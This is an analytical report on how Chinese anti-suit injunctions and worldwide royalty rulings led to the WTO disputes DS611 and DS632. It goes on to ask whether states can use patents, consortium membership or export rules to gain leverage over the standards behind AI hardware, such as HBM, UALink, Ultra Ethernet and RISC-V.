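English courts have issued such orders since the fifteenth century, and an American court used one in 2012 to stop Motorola from enforcing a German sales ban against Microsoft. China's courts began using them in SEP disputes in 2020. In the first case, a German court had ruled against Huawei in a suit by Conversant, a patent licensing firm. China's Supreme People's Court forbade Conversant to enforce the German ruling until the two companies' case in China was over.

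Courts in Shenzhen and Wuhan then issued orders against Conversant again, and against Sharp of Japan, InterDigital of the United States and Ericsson of Sweden. Some orders were extremely broad. The order the Wuhan court issued against InterDigital at Xiaomi's request covered litigation in courts around the world.

A company could be fined up to 1 million yuan for each day it disobeyed such an order. Lewis Silkin's *WTO rules in favour of China in EU patent enforcement complaint* (2025) puts the daily amount at more than €130,000, which comes to more than €47 million over a year. In the invented example above, a patent owner that defied the order for a year could lose more in fines than the $40 million it was trying to protect.

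Courts in Germany and India responded with anti-anti-suit injunctions, which forbid a party from seeking or enforcing an anti-suit injunction elsewhere. In some disputes, courts then issued orders against the anti-anti-suit injunctions.

The Chinese injunctions are good evidence of state strategy. A report from the Supreme People's Court called for an anti-suit injunction system "with Chinese characteristics" and for protecting judicial sovereignty. The Standing Committee of China's legislature endorsed the policy. These documents are among the evidence in the WTO's final ruling in *China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (DS611, 2025).

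But private companies brought the lawsuits, and they requested all five injunctions to reduce their own royalty bills. One of them was Samsung, which used the Wuhan court against Ericsson. So besides protecting Chinese companies, the policy made China an attractive place for any manufacturer to bring a royalty dispute, which gave Chinese courts more say over prices worldwide.

### How the EU won DS611

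The EU complained to the WTO in February 2022 that both the general policy and the five injunctions violated TRIPS, the WTO's treaty on intellectual property. It also complained that China had failed to publish some of the decisions.

The WTO panel's report became public in April 2025, and China won on the main points. The panel found that China did have an unwritten policy on anti-suit injunctions and should have published the InterDigital decision, but that the policy itself did not break the treaty.

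The EU appealed, and China cross-appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body could not hear the appeals because the United States has spent six years blocking the appointment of new members. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports the most recent block. The EU and China belong to a group of WTO members that use arbitrators instead, and three arbitrators ruled on 21 July 2025.

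The arbitrators disagreed with the panel about the first sentence of Article 1.1 of the TRIPS Agreement: "Members shall give effect to the provisions of this Agreement." The panel had taken this to mean that each country must apply the treaty within its own legal system. China gave the owners of Chinese patents all the rights the treaty requires, so in the panel's view it had met this obligation.

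The arbitrators thought that "give effect" meant keeping the treaty working as well as passing the right laws. Because patents are territorial, the treaty relies on every country having a functioning patent system. They reasoned that these systems could not function if countries were free to obstruct one another's, so each country must apply the treaty at home "without frustrating the functioning of the systems" of other members.

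They then applied this to the rights in Article 28. Article 28.1 guarantees a patent owner's right to exclude others, which the owner exercises mainly by suing. An order that stops the owner of a German patent from suing in German courts therefore frustrates a right that Germany granted.

Article 28.2 gives patent owners the right to conclude licences. The owner of a SEP has given up its freedom to refuse a licence, but only in return for FRAND terms, which the two sides are supposed to negotiate in good faith. The manufacturer has a reason to negotiate because the owner could sue it for infringement. The Chinese injunctions removed this risk and so weakened the owner's position.

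The arbitrators also looked at how Chinese courts decided whether to issue an injunction. The courts considered five factors, including the public interest and respect for foreign courts, but not how the injunction would affect the owner's rights under foreign patents.

The EU won only part of its case. The arbitrators rejected its claims under the treaty's articles on enforcement procedures and injunctions and did not rule on the five individual orders.

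### Did the arbitrators go too far?

China argued that TRIPS sets minimum standards for each country's own territory and does not deal with lawsuits that cross borders. It said an injunction against Conversant left the company's German patent intact and at most gave Conversant a temporary reason not to use it. China also said that the EU had treated separate court decisions as a policy and had not shown that anyone had accepted an unfairly low royalty.

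The last point is the strongest part of China's defence. All five disputes ended in a settlement and a licence, and the arbitrators did not find any royalty to be below a FRAND rate. They relied on the weaker bargaining position of patent owners, and held that signing a contract does not prove a company was free to negotiate it. Francisco Hernández Fernández, in a paper discussed in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Hernández on Judicial Extraterritoriality* (2026), cautions that a change in bargaining power does not by itself prove harm to competition.

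Syam makes a broader criticism, arguing that TRIPS binds governments, while the Chinese orders applied to companies and did not prevent Germany from keeping its courts open. Syam also argues that the arbitrators turned Article 1.1 into an independent source of obligations, which the EU had not asked for, and that governments could now use the award to challenge public health measures. For example, if one country caps the price of a medicine and a second country bases its own prices on those in the first, the patent owner earns less in the second country and might say that the cap had frustrated its patent there.

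The medicine example is not very convincing, because the second country chose to copy the first one's prices and the price cap does not stop anyone from going to court. The arbitrators also wrote that whether a measure frustrates foreign rights depends on the treaty provision and the circumstances. They found violations only when they read Article 1.1 together with Article 28.

Syam's argument from the treaty's wording is stronger. The text does not mention other countries' patent systems, so the arbitrators had to infer the duty from the treaty's purpose. Their inference is reasonable, because a patent owner's right to sue means little if a foreign court can fine the owner for suing, but the panel's narrower reading fits the text at least as well.

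The award does not ban all anti-suit injunctions. China IPR's *The WTO's Arbitral Decision on Chinese SEP Practices in DS/611* (2025) suggests that a court could still stop a party from interfering with that court's proceedings, or issue an injunction if both sides had agreed to let it set the rate. The arbitrators did not define the limits.

### Has China given up the policy?

China's commerce ministry criticised the award but promised to comply. China then told the WTO that its Supreme People's Court had issued a notice on 23 September 2025 withdrawing the policy. The EU has since published a notice of the withdrawal.

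There are reasons to doubt China's compliance. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reports that ordinary searches of the court's websites in April 2026 did not turn up the court's notice, even though the case was partly about unpublished decisions. Official Chinese materials also continue to describe the InterDigital injunction as an achievement. But China IPR knew of no new anti-suit injunctions in cases over standard-essential patents since the award.

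Chinese courts seem to have stopped issuing such injunctions well before the award. Rouse's *Chinese SEP practices under WTO challenge* found no sign of one after the EU filed its complaint in February 2022. The complaint, or the counter-orders from German and Indian courts, may therefore have done more than the award to end the practice.

According to Rouse, Chinese courts kept setting worldwide royalty rates, but without injunctions to protect them. A phone maker could still get most of what it wanted from a court-set rate, so the EU brought a second case.

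### DS632 and the question of consent

The EU opened DS632 on 20 January 2025, six months before it won the first case. Consultations in April 2025 failed. In February 2026 the EU asked for a panel and China blocked the request, which the rules allow a member to do only once. The WTO established the panel on 19 March 2026. Sixteen other members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, have reserved the right to take part as third parties. On 22 October 2026, Comparative Patent Remedies still described the case as pending.

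The EU is challenging the power of Chinese courts to set binding worldwide terms "without the consent of both parties", as stated in *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026), a record from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Once a court has imposed a worldwide licence, the manufacturer can use the patents everywhere, so the owner can no longer enforce them against it in Europe or negotiate a different price there. The EU relies on the same TRIPS articles as before, and on a rule in the Paris Convention, an older patent treaty, that patents on one invention in different countries are independent of each other.

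The EU is also open about its industrial interest. The European Commission says Chinese rulings force European companies to lower their worldwide rates, "giving Chinese manufacturers using European technology an unfair advantage" (quoted in Agence Europe, *EU refers China to WTO panel in response to Chinese trade practices*).

DS632 looks harder for the EU to win than DS611 because a royalty ruling, unlike an anti-suit injunction, does not openly forbid a company to use foreign courts. The Munich court had the Chinese and English decisions in front of it in the Samsung case and still gave its own figure, so a Chinese ruling does not prevent a European court from reaching a different result. However, a patent owner with a business in China may not dare to ignore a Chinese judgment, even if a German court would.

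The meaning of "consent" is another difficulty. Patent owners give ETSI an irrevocable promise, governed by French law, to license on FRAND terms, and French, American and British courts have all accepted that manufacturers can enforce it. Wolters Kluwer asks why a patent owner that has made this promise has not already consented to a court deciding what the promise requires. If the EU answers that manufacturers cannot go to court over it, the promise loses much of its value, even though the EU's own competition rules expect standards bodies to secure effective access to their standards.

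The EU could reply that a patent owner can promise to offer fair terms without agreeing to let any court in the world set them. The distinction is sensible, but it would apply to courts in London as well as in Chongqing.

Hernández Fernández reads the DS611 award narrowly, to mean that countries must not seriously frustrate one another's patent systems but that their courts may still hear disputes involving foreign patents. Thomas Cotter, the law professor who writes Comparative Patent Remedies, is inclined to agree. If the panel also reads the award this way, the EU will have to show what Chinese rate-setting prevents patent owners from doing in practice.

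### Do British and European courts do the same?

ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy to the extent that it ever existed* argues that the EU's complaints about China now apply even more strongly to the United Kingdom. English courts set worldwide rates, and ip fray reports that they are prepared to do so even for patents that everyone agrees are not essential to a standard. Manufacturers can now start these cases as well as patent owners. The UK Supreme Court has also confirmed that they may bring FRAND claims against patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together.

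English courts also offer interim licences, which cover the period until the court sets a final rate. The court declares that a patent owner acting in good faith would grant such a licence, usually at a price about halfway between the two sides' offers. If the maker in the invented example had offered $0.60 against the owner's $1.00, the midpoint would be $0.80 a phone. In Samsung's dispute with ZTE, the Court of Appeal added that a later ruling on the final terms, even by a foreign court, could change the price.

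The declaration does not order the owner to do anything, and the owner faces no daily fines if it refuses a licence, but refusing could show that it has broken its promise to license fairly. If the owner agrees, the manufacturer has a licence, and the owner's lawsuits in Germany lose their purpose for the time being. An interim licence can therefore have much the same practical effect as an anti-suit injunction. The owner also receives some payment in the meantime, which it did not under the Chinese injunctions.

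German courts put more pressure on the manufacturer by banning its products within Germany unless it takes a worldwide licence on acceptable terms. Wolters Kluwer calls this a "back door" to global licensing, because the manufacturer needs a worldwide licence to lift a ban that applies only in Germany. The Unified Patent Court (UPC), which many EU countries share, takes a similar approach. Cotter sees a tension between the DS611 award and Germany's use of bans to encourage global settlements.

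A German ban, though, covers only a German patent and German sales, and the manufacturer can avoid it by leaving the German market. A patent owner that loses a worldwide rate case in China cannot avoid the ruling's effect on its patents in other countries by leaving China. The EU's position is easier to defend against a comparison with Germany than against one with Britain, whose courts also let manufacturers bring the case.

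European courts have meanwhile used counter-orders against each other. The UPC issued anti-anti-suit injunctions in cases between Huawei and the American router maker Netgear, and between Broadcom and the Taiwanese chip designer Realtek. In 2025, in a dispute that involved no Chinese court or company, InterDigital persuaded the UPC's Mannheim division to issue an order meant to stop Amazon from undermining patent cases in the UPC. The division did not hear Amazon first. The English High Court responded with an injunction that limited the use of the European orders against the English case.

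These fights suggest that courts guard their own authority even when they have no domestic company to protect. InterDigital and Amazon are both American companies. A desire to help Chinese manufacturers could by itself explain China's anti-suit injunctions, but European judges have used comparable tools without a similar motive.

The Commission tried to make disputes within the EU more orderly. In 2023 it proposed a regulation that would have created a public register of SEPs, with checks on whether a sample of them really were essential. Before suing, companies would also have had to start a procedure for proposing FRAND terms, overseen by the EU's intellectual property office. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Syam notes that the proposal itself allowed for global rates, although the results would not have been binding.

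The courts have no common procedure, so each has developed its own. One chamber of the Munich court has published guidelines on how it handles FRAND cases and calculates royalties. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Munich's FRAND Guidance Deepens Divide In SEP Framework* say the guidelines give manufacturers a clear way to challenge an offer, but may increase the differences between Europe's patent courts.

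Arbitration would avoid some of the competition, because both sides would agree on who sets the price. In September 2026 the English Court of Appeal accepted arbitration as a way to settle global terms when the patent owner asks for it, according to WilmerHale's *English Court of Appeal Approves Choice of Arbitration as Global (F)RAND Venue* (2026). But a manufacturer that expects a better rate from a court has little reason to agree to it.

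### What carries over to AI hardware

None of the five Chinese injunctions concerned AI accelerators, HBM or advanced packaging, and neither WTO case has changed anyone's access to them. Setting global royalty rates mainly affects how much a manufacturer pays. A royalty of about a dollar matters on a $170 phone, but it would not affect who can buy an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The sales bans that patent owners seek in Germany threaten supply more than the royalty rulings do.

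The same legal reasoning could apply to AI hardware, because it depends on the promise to license rather than the product. Memory makers have made such promises at JEDEC. Samsung, which had already gone to a Chinese court against Ericsson, might in principle have asked one to set a worldwide rate for Netlist's memory patents. A low rate would have given Samsung more leverage in the settlement talks. A Chinese memory maker could try the same against foreign owners of patents on the HBM standard.

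A company asking a court to set a worldwide rate for HBM patents would first have to persuade it that JEDEC's promise works like ETSI's. The case law on worldwide rates grew out of ETSI's rules and French contract law, and JEDEC has different rules. The incentive to seek such a rate is also smaller than in telecoms, because only a few companies make HBM and they can often trade licences with one another.

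This kind of ruling does not cover most of the valuable technology in an accelerator. A court that sets a FRAND rate is enforcing a company's commitment to license its patents. TSMC has not promised to license its manufacturing process to anyone who asks, and Nvidia has made no such promise for NVLink, so a court would have little basis for forcing either company to license a rival. Setting a royalty for a patent also would not give a rival access to trade secrets.

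Networking is a closer match because data centres use Ethernet and other shared standards. Who controls those standards is a separate question from what they cost. Chip companies already use the same counter-orders as phone companies, as in Broadcom's dispute with Realtek. But Realtek is best known for chips in ordinary computers and home networks, not AI accelerators.

The DS611 award may matter more for chips than the royalty rulings do, because Article 28 protects all patents, not only those essential to a standard. If a Chinese court ordered Micron not to enforce its memory patents abroad, the countries that had granted those patents could use the award to argue that China had broken the treaty. Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* predicts that the award will also discourage German, British and American courts from issuing similar injunctions.

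That seems optimistic in the American case. The United States has not joined the appeal arrangement that the EU and China used, so it could appeal any panel report against it to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The report would then not be binding.

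## Can a state control the standards that AI hardware depends on?

The WTO cases concern the price of patents on finished standards. A government might gain more by deciding what goes into a standard, or who may use it. But companies write the standards for AI data centres, and most of the companies leading that work are American. The US government can restrict who takes part. When it restricted Huawei in 2019, however, it also drove American engineers out of standards work. China has gained the most influence in RISC-V, an open standard for processors.

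### What each standard does

An accelerator exchanges data with its memory, a general-purpose processor and other accelerators. Industry groups set the standards for most of these connections, but Nvidia and Huawei each have their own link.

| Standard | What it does | Who runs it | Patent terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Connects stacked memory to a processor | JEDEC | RAND |
| PCIe | Connects a processor to accelerators, drives and network cards | PCI-SIG | In the members' rules |
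| CXL | Lets processors and other devices share memory over PCIe wiring | CXL Consortium | In the members' rules |
| UCIe | Joins small chips inside one package | UCIe Consortium | In the members' rules |
| UALink | Links accelerators in a group | UALink Consortium | In the members' rules |
| Ultra Ethernet | Adapts Ethernet to large AI networks | Ultra Ethernet Consortium | RAND |
| RISC-V | Defines the basic commands that a processor understands | RISC-V International | Free to use |
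| NVLink | Links accelerators in Nvidia's systems | Nvidia | Nvidia chooses its licensees |
| UnifiedBus | Links accelerators in Huawei's systems | Huawei | Huawei offers it free to partners |

Large chips are hard to make without defects, so designers split them into smaller pieces called chiplets. UCIe is a standard connection that lets designers combine chiplets from different companies.

UALink and Ultra Ethernet both connect accelerators, but over different distances. UALink lets accelerators read and write each other's memory directly, and its first version was designed for groups of up to 1,024, according to TechPowerUp. Ultra Ethernet connects the wider network, and its engineers are changing how equipment moves data and signals congestion.

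### Who may join, and what members promise

Almost any company can join these groups at the lower levels. UALink Consortium's *Join Us* lists annual dues of $3,000 for an "adopter", plus $2,000 in the first year. The adopter gets the final specification and may build products under the membership agreement's intellectual property protections. A "contributor" pays $15,000 a year, plus $10,000 at the start, and can also join the technical working groups.

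UCIe works in much the same way. In 2022 the UCIe Consortium's *Participation Agreement* set first-year fees of $5,000 for adopters, $20,000 for contributors and $50,000 for promoters. Members and their affiliates must follow the consortium's intellectual property policy, including any later changes. Newcomers can join only as contributors or adopters (UCIe Consortium's *Become A Member*).

These fees are trivial for a chip company, but the legal protection that comes with membership matters. If members have promised licences only to one another, a company that loses its membership can still read a published specification but may no longer be safe from the other members' patents. A government could therefore expose a foreign company to patent lawsuits by forcing a consortium to expel it, even if the government owns no patents itself.

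Ultra Ethernet's members promise to license their patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms, which allow them to charge a royalty. The Joint Development Foundation, an American organisation, provides the group's legal structure. Under the membership agreement it publishes, a company that leaves generally stays bound by its patent promise for anything that was in a draft 45 days before it left. JEDEC also binds non-members if they send a representative to any part of a committee meeting. Both rules make it harder for a company to learn what a standard will contain and then leave so that it can charge freely for its patents.

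PCI-SIG puts its patent terms in Article 15 of its bylaws, as the directory entry *Peripheral Component Interconnect Special Interests Group (PCI-SIG)* (2015) notes.

### How a company wins influence

Most influence over a standard comes from submitting proposals. An engineer who brings a working design to a committee gives the other members something to amend, and a rival who dislikes it has to produce a better one. This favours companies that can spare good engineers for years of meetings.

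The chair of a standards body has some control over its agenda. At the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, the chair leads the steering committee, organises meetings and votes, and identifies new working groups. The first chair came from Meta, and an AMD engineer later took over. The first steering committee had members from eight American companies and one European company, Atos of France.

Ultra Ethernet's steering committee seeks consensus first and votes only if that fails. Each company has one vote, however many engineers it sends. A decision needs the support of at least three quarters of active members, meaning those that attended at least half of the last four meetings. With ten active members, eight must vote in favour, so three can block a decision. A government that controlled three of those companies could therefore hold up a standard, but it would need other members' votes to get one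 adopted.

The steering committee also approves new members and can expel a member by the same three-quarters vote. Lower-level contributors can work on the technology but cannot vote when consensus fails.

American companies hold most of the leading positions at UALink too. All nine companies on its founding board were American, including AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft (UALink Consortium (2024)). Apple, Synopsys and China's Alibaba Cloud joined the board later, according to NAND Research's *UALink Consortium Expands Board, adds Apple, Alibaba Cloud & Synopsys*.

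UCIe is more international. Its ten founders included TSMC, Samsung and Arm, and Alibaba and Nvidia won seats on its board in 2022 (UCIe Consortium, *UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express) Consortium Announces Incorporation and New Board Members*, 2022). *Updates on UCIe Technology* (Das Sharma, 2024) lists two Chinese companies among the members, the chip designer Unisoc and the packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics.

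A company can shape a consortium's standard and still see customers choose another technology. AMD helped to found UALink, but its first Helios systems, which compete with Nvidia's Vera Rubin, carry UALink's commands over Ethernet equipment (Shilov (2026), *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*). In December 2026 Marvell cancelled its UALink-specific switches and turned to products that use Ethernet. Its chief executive, quoting a networking industry saying, said "Ethernet always wins" (Shilov (2026), *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*). A government that had spent two years placing its companies on UALink's committees would have gained little from the effort.

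### Why patent counts overstate power

In telecoms, people often compare companies, and sometimes countries, by how many patents they have declared essential to a standard. These counts are easy to find but do not measure control very well.

ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, asks members to report patents that "might be" essential if it adopts their proposals. Some companies therefore declare patents before anyone knows what the standard will contain. ETSI does not check whether the patents are essential. Mondaq's *Analysis of SEP Disclosure Practices and Policies of Standards Organizations* describes a declaration as mainly a statement that the owner intends to license the patent.

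Owners also have reasons to declare too many patents. A patent they fail to declare could be harder to enforce later, while an unnecessary declaration has little downside and makes their portfolio look stronger in royalty talks.

Suppose one company declares 1,000 patents essential to a standard, but only a tenth of them are, while another declares 300 and half are. The first company then has 100 essential patents and the second has 150. Even a count of essential patents doesn't reflect whether a court would find them valid or whether they cover important features.

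Government policy can inflate the numbers further, as the Munich court noted about China's incentives to file patents. A count at JEDEC could be too low, though, because members do not have to search for relevant patents and companies that never attend do not have to disclose any.

### How Washington kept its own engineers out

The US government's most direct intervention in hardware standards was partly accidental. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to send it technology covered by US export rules. In export law, "technology" includes unpublished technical information, so an American engineer who explained a new idea at a standards meeting might have broken the law if somebody from Huawei was present.

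Huawei was one of the main contributors to 5G, so American companies could hardly avoid working with it. Six days after the listing, the department issued a temporary licence that let them keep developing 5G standards with Huawei. It eventually ran until August 2020.

A June 2020 rule replaced it but covered only certain low-level technology, only Huawei and its affiliates, and only organisations that met an official definition of a standards body. American companies complained that this left too much doubt, especially when other companies on the Entity List attended the same meetings. Some companies stopped sharing information. Standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, the July 2024 rule meant to solve the problem.

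The Bureau had already extended the permission in September 2022 to other companies on the Entity List, but only to those listed under one section of the rules. American engineers still needed a licence to share technology with the more than 400 companies it had added under other sections since June 2020.

In July 2024 the Bureau took a simpler approach and removed qualifying standards work from its export rules altogether. Two conditions remain important:

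- The technology must be low-level. It must be missing from the main control list or be on it only for anti-terrorism reasons, although the rule makes an exception for some encryption technology.
- The standard must already be public, or the participants must intend to publish it.

The Bureau argued that losing American leadership in standards was a greater threat to national security than sharing low-level technology. If Americans stayed out of standards bodies, other countries would write the standards and American companies would have to build products to fit them. One commenter added that Chinese companies shut out of a standards body might keep quiet about security flaws they had found in shared technology.

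Much of this evidence came from companies and standards organisations that had their own reasons to want fewer restrictions. But they had little reason to invent the problem, and the Bureau had to loosen this control three times in five years, though it normally tightens controls on Chinese companies.

The exemption has limits for AI hardware. An American engineer may discuss with someone from a listed Chinese company how a network link should behave, but may not hand over controlled methods for making advanced chips, even if doing so would improve the standard. A specification that a consortium plans to share only with its members might also fall outside the exemption. Ultra Ethernet's agreement leaves each member responsible for obtaining any export licence it needs, so a cautious company lawyer could still stop engineers from attending meetings. If they miss three of four meetings, their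 company no longer counts in votes.

### American and Chinese standards strategies

The Biden administration published a national standards strategy for critical and emerging technology in May 2023. Its four objectives are investment, participation, workforce, and "integrity and inclusivity", and its priority areas include communications and networking. It relies on private companies to write the standards, with the government in what the Bureau calls a "consultative role". This makes it hard for an administration to direct the result, since even two American companies, such as Intel and Nvidia, may want different designs.

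The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more confrontational. It calls on the United States to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and says that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That part of the plan is about organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union, where governments have seats, unlike at UALink or JEDEC.

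China's government plays a larger role in standards. In October 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national outline for standards policy that encouraged Chinese companies to take part in international standards work and set a target of adopting at least 85% of international standards as national standards by 2025. China was therefore trying to follow more global standards while gaining influence over them, which does not fit well with the idea that Beijing simply wants a separate technical system.

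### Why China likes RISC-V

An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor understands, such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch this value from memory". Software prepared for one instruction set will not run directly on another. Intel and AMD control x86, the set used in most servers, and Arm controls its main rival. Another set, RISC-V, is free to use and modify. Shen (2026) reports in *World working together 'as one ecosystem' on RISC-V chip research* that this has made RISC-V popular in China as US technology restrictions have tightened.

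In AI data centres, an instruction set matters mainly for the general-purpose processors beside the accelerators and for the small controllers inside the accelerators. Nvidia uses RISC-V controllers in its GPUs.

RISC-V removes one way of cutting off a Chinese chip company. Arm can stop delivering new designs, but nobody can take back the RISC-V specification, which thousands of engineers have already downloaded. A company using RISC-V still has to design a processor or buy a design, then find a foundry to make it, and Chinese companies face much tighter limits on foundry access. Free use of the instruction set also doesn't protect the company from outsiders' patents on particular ways of building a fast processor.

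China's position is much stronger in RISC-V than in UALink or Ultra Ethernet. 快科技's *开源芯片挡不住！中美RISC-V合作反而加深* (2026) reports that RISC-V International has 89 Chinese and 87 American institutional members, together 42% of the total. Of the premier members, the highest tier, 50% are Chinese and 38% American. In August 2026 the board approved a memory-protection extension led by a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

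Shanghai Jiao Tong is a public university, so the Chinese state probably paid for some of that work. But funding is weak evidence that the state directed it, and American companies can use the extension as freely as Chinese ones. The Chinese premier members often compete with each other. Their share of the seats would amount to Chinese control only if they voted together, and only on questions that a simple majority could decide.

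There are clearer signs of state support within China. In March 2025 Reuters reported that eight government bodies were drafting guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips nationwide. Ni Guangnan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering has said that RISC-V now has 25% of the world processor market. He is presumably counting chips rather than their value, because many RISC-V processors are tiny, cheap controllers.

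RISC-V is also moving into servers. A specification finished in the first half of 2026 gives RISC-V servers a common interface between hardware and software, removing an important obstacle to their use in data centres, according to 钛媒体's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根*. Alibaba's new C950 processor runs at up to 3.2 gigahertz, and each core scores above 70 on the SPECint2006 benchmark, a record for RISC-V. But the benchmark's publisher retired it in 2018, so the score does not show how the chip compares with current server processors from Intel, AMD or Arm's customers.

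#### Should Congress restrict it?

In October 2023 several members of Congress from both parties, including Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Mike Gallagher, urged the Biden administration to act on RISC-V. Gallagher wanted the government to require Americans to get an export licence before working on it with any Chinese organisation. Supporters of such limits argued that China was using RISC-V to get around American control of chip design, and that American engineers should not help it do so.

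RISC-V weakens a possible source of American leverage, and a licence requirement would have come too late to restore it. US export rules generally do not cover published information, so Chinese companies could have kept using everything already in the standard. The organisation behind RISC-V had also moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions.

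American companies would most likely have left meetings while Chinese companies stayed, as happened after Huawei's listing. Because Chinese companies already hold half of the premier memberships, the United States would have given up more influence over RISC-V than it risked losing in 5G.

Cooperation on RISC-V has continued. In October 2026 the chief technology officer of MIPS, an American supplier of processor designs, said it was working closely with Chinese companies on RISC-V standards, 快科技 reported. At a conference in July, Alibaba's Qi Xiaoning described companies from the United States, China, India, Brazil and Europe as "one unified ecosystem". Alibaba sells RISC-V processor designs and so has a commercial interest in saying this, but the membership figures support it.

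### NVLink and UnifiedBus

A company that owns a successful link outright has more control than any member of a consortium. Nvidia, for example, can change NVLink without a vote.

Nvidia has partly opened the link through NVLink Fusion. The American start-up d-Matrix will use it to link its Raptor AI chips (Holloway, 2026, *d-Matrix to use Nvidia NVLink Fusion tech in AI servers*), and the South Korean companies Rebellions and SK Telecom are also attaching their own accelerators (Schilling, *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion*). These companies get a proven link without developing one, but they depend on a competitor for it. UALink's founders wanted to give chip designers an alternative (Blocks and Files, *UALink Consortium invites new members to shape open AI interconnect standard*). Marvell's retreat leaves those designers with fewer choices unless Ethernet can serve the same purpose.

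Huawei has gone further towards openness. In September 2025 it announced that partners could freely use UnifiedBus 2.0, which makes thousands of AI processors work as one machine, according to CRN Asia's *Huawei's open-source gambit* (2025). In its slides, Huawei presents UnifiedBus as a single replacement for many links, including PCIe, CXL, InfiniBand and NVLink. A revised version, 2.0.1, followed in May 2026 (Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)*).

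US restrictions keep Huawei from the best foundries, so its individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's and it has to connect more of them. If other Chinese companies used the same link between chips, more suppliers would make switches, cables and software for it, which would lower Huawei's costs.

Huawei released its *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, whose standard text lets anyone copy and adapt the document but expressly excludes patent rights. A chip designer that wanted to build UnifiedBus into a product would therefore need a separate patent promise from Huawei, ideally one that would still apply if the two companies became rivals.

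Huawei's release serves Beijing's aim of depending less on American technology, but Huawei would have wanted more partners even without a government order. Chinese industry has not united behind Huawei's standard. Alibaba, one of China's largest buyers of AI hardware, took a seat on the board of UALink, which develops a competing standard.

### Does telecom-style leverage carry over?

A country is unlikely to be able to collect royalties from a rival's data centres, or block them, through patents on the standards for links between accelerators. It is more plausible with patents on memory standards. Some people expect the country with the most patents on AI hardware standards to gain this power, by analogy with 5G, where Chinese companies that own patents can demand royalties from almost every phone maker in the world.

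A phone maker cannot replace 5G with something else, because its phones have to work on networks that other companies built, in any country their owners visit. A data centre operator buys the equipment at both ends of the cable, so it can choose any link that works. If the owner of a UALink patent asked for too much, the operator could use Ethernet or NVLink. Marvell's decision shows how quickly the industry can change its plans, even without a patent dispute.

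Large buyers of AI hardware also help write its standards. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all on UALink's founding board, and they would end up paying most of any royalty. In telecoms, companies such as Ericsson and InterDigital earn a lot from licensing, and many phone makers had little say in the standards they now pay for. The large AI buyers have the board seats and purchasing power to resist a similar arrangement.

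Cross-licences reduce the leverage further, since AMD, Intel and Broadcom each own large patent portfolios and none would gain much from demanding royalties from the others. A patent licensing firm could still buy an essential patent from a struggling chip company and sue, though under many standards bodies' rules the seller's RAND promise would bind the new owner.

NVLink and UnifiedBus are outside this system. A company that wants to use NVLink needs Nvidia's cooperation as well as a patent licence, because Nvidia also supplies designs and keeps developing the link. Nvidia can refuse for any reason that competition law allows. This gives Nvidia more leverage than the owner of an essential patent has. But that leverage comes from having a product that customers want, and the US government can use it only by regulating Nvidia.

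Memory is different because accelerators and HBM usually come from different companies, so they need a shared interface. An accelerator designed for HBM4 cannot switch to another kind of memory without a major redesign. Owners of memory patents have long used this dependence. In 2006 a jury awarded Rambus, an American designer of memory interfaces, $307 million against Hynix, now SK Hynix, and the court later cut this to $134 million. Hynix argued that Rambus had broken JEDEC's membership rules by failing to disclose patents. The companies settled in 2013.

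JEDEC revised its patent policy in June 2010 to require standard forms for disclosing patents and refusing licences. Netlist still sued Samsung and Micron over memory, and in 2026 both agreed to pay for five-year licences. Netlist and Rambus are both private American companies, and two of the three companies they pursued were from South Korea, an American ally. HBM patents would be a state's best source of telecom-style leverage over AI hardware, but nobody has yet used them that way.

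### What a split would cost

Complete technical separation would be expensive, but the price would vary greatly from one standard to another.

Rival standards for linking accelerators would cost the least. Nvidia's and Huawei's systems already use different links, and few customers need to put both companies' accelerators in the same rack. China has to pay for its own switch chips and software and spread the expense over fewer customers. Huawei says UnifiedBus can run over ordinary Ethernet, which would let Chinese companies still use some of the world's networking equipment. American companies lose potential sales in China, though export controls have already closed much of that market to their most advanced AI hardware.

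A split in RISC-V would hurt both sides more, because companies now share the work of adapting operating systems and programming tools to one instruction set. With two incompatible versions, they would have to do much of that work twice. China would lose the contributions of American engineers just as it is trying to move RISC-V into servers. American companies would lose their influence over the version that Chinese companies used and might export.

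Separate memory standards would probably hurt China most. The three leading HBM makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, all follow JEDEC standards, and a Chinese manufacturer that does the same can hope to sell to any accelerator designer. A separate Chinese standard would tie the country's accelerators to domestic memory makers, which are behind the leaders and have less capacity. The three leaders would lose little at first because HBM is scarce and they could sell theirs elsewhere. They would suffer later if Chinese memory became good and cheap enough for other countries to adopt the Chinese standard, which American and South Korean engineers would have had no part in writing.

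## How do Washington and Beijing turn complaints about intellectual property into trade measures?

A company that believes a rival has stolen its technology normally has to prove it in court before the rival is penalized. A government can impose tariffs, export restrictions or sanctions over the alleged theft without waiting for such proof, and can apply them to companies that had no part in the dispute.

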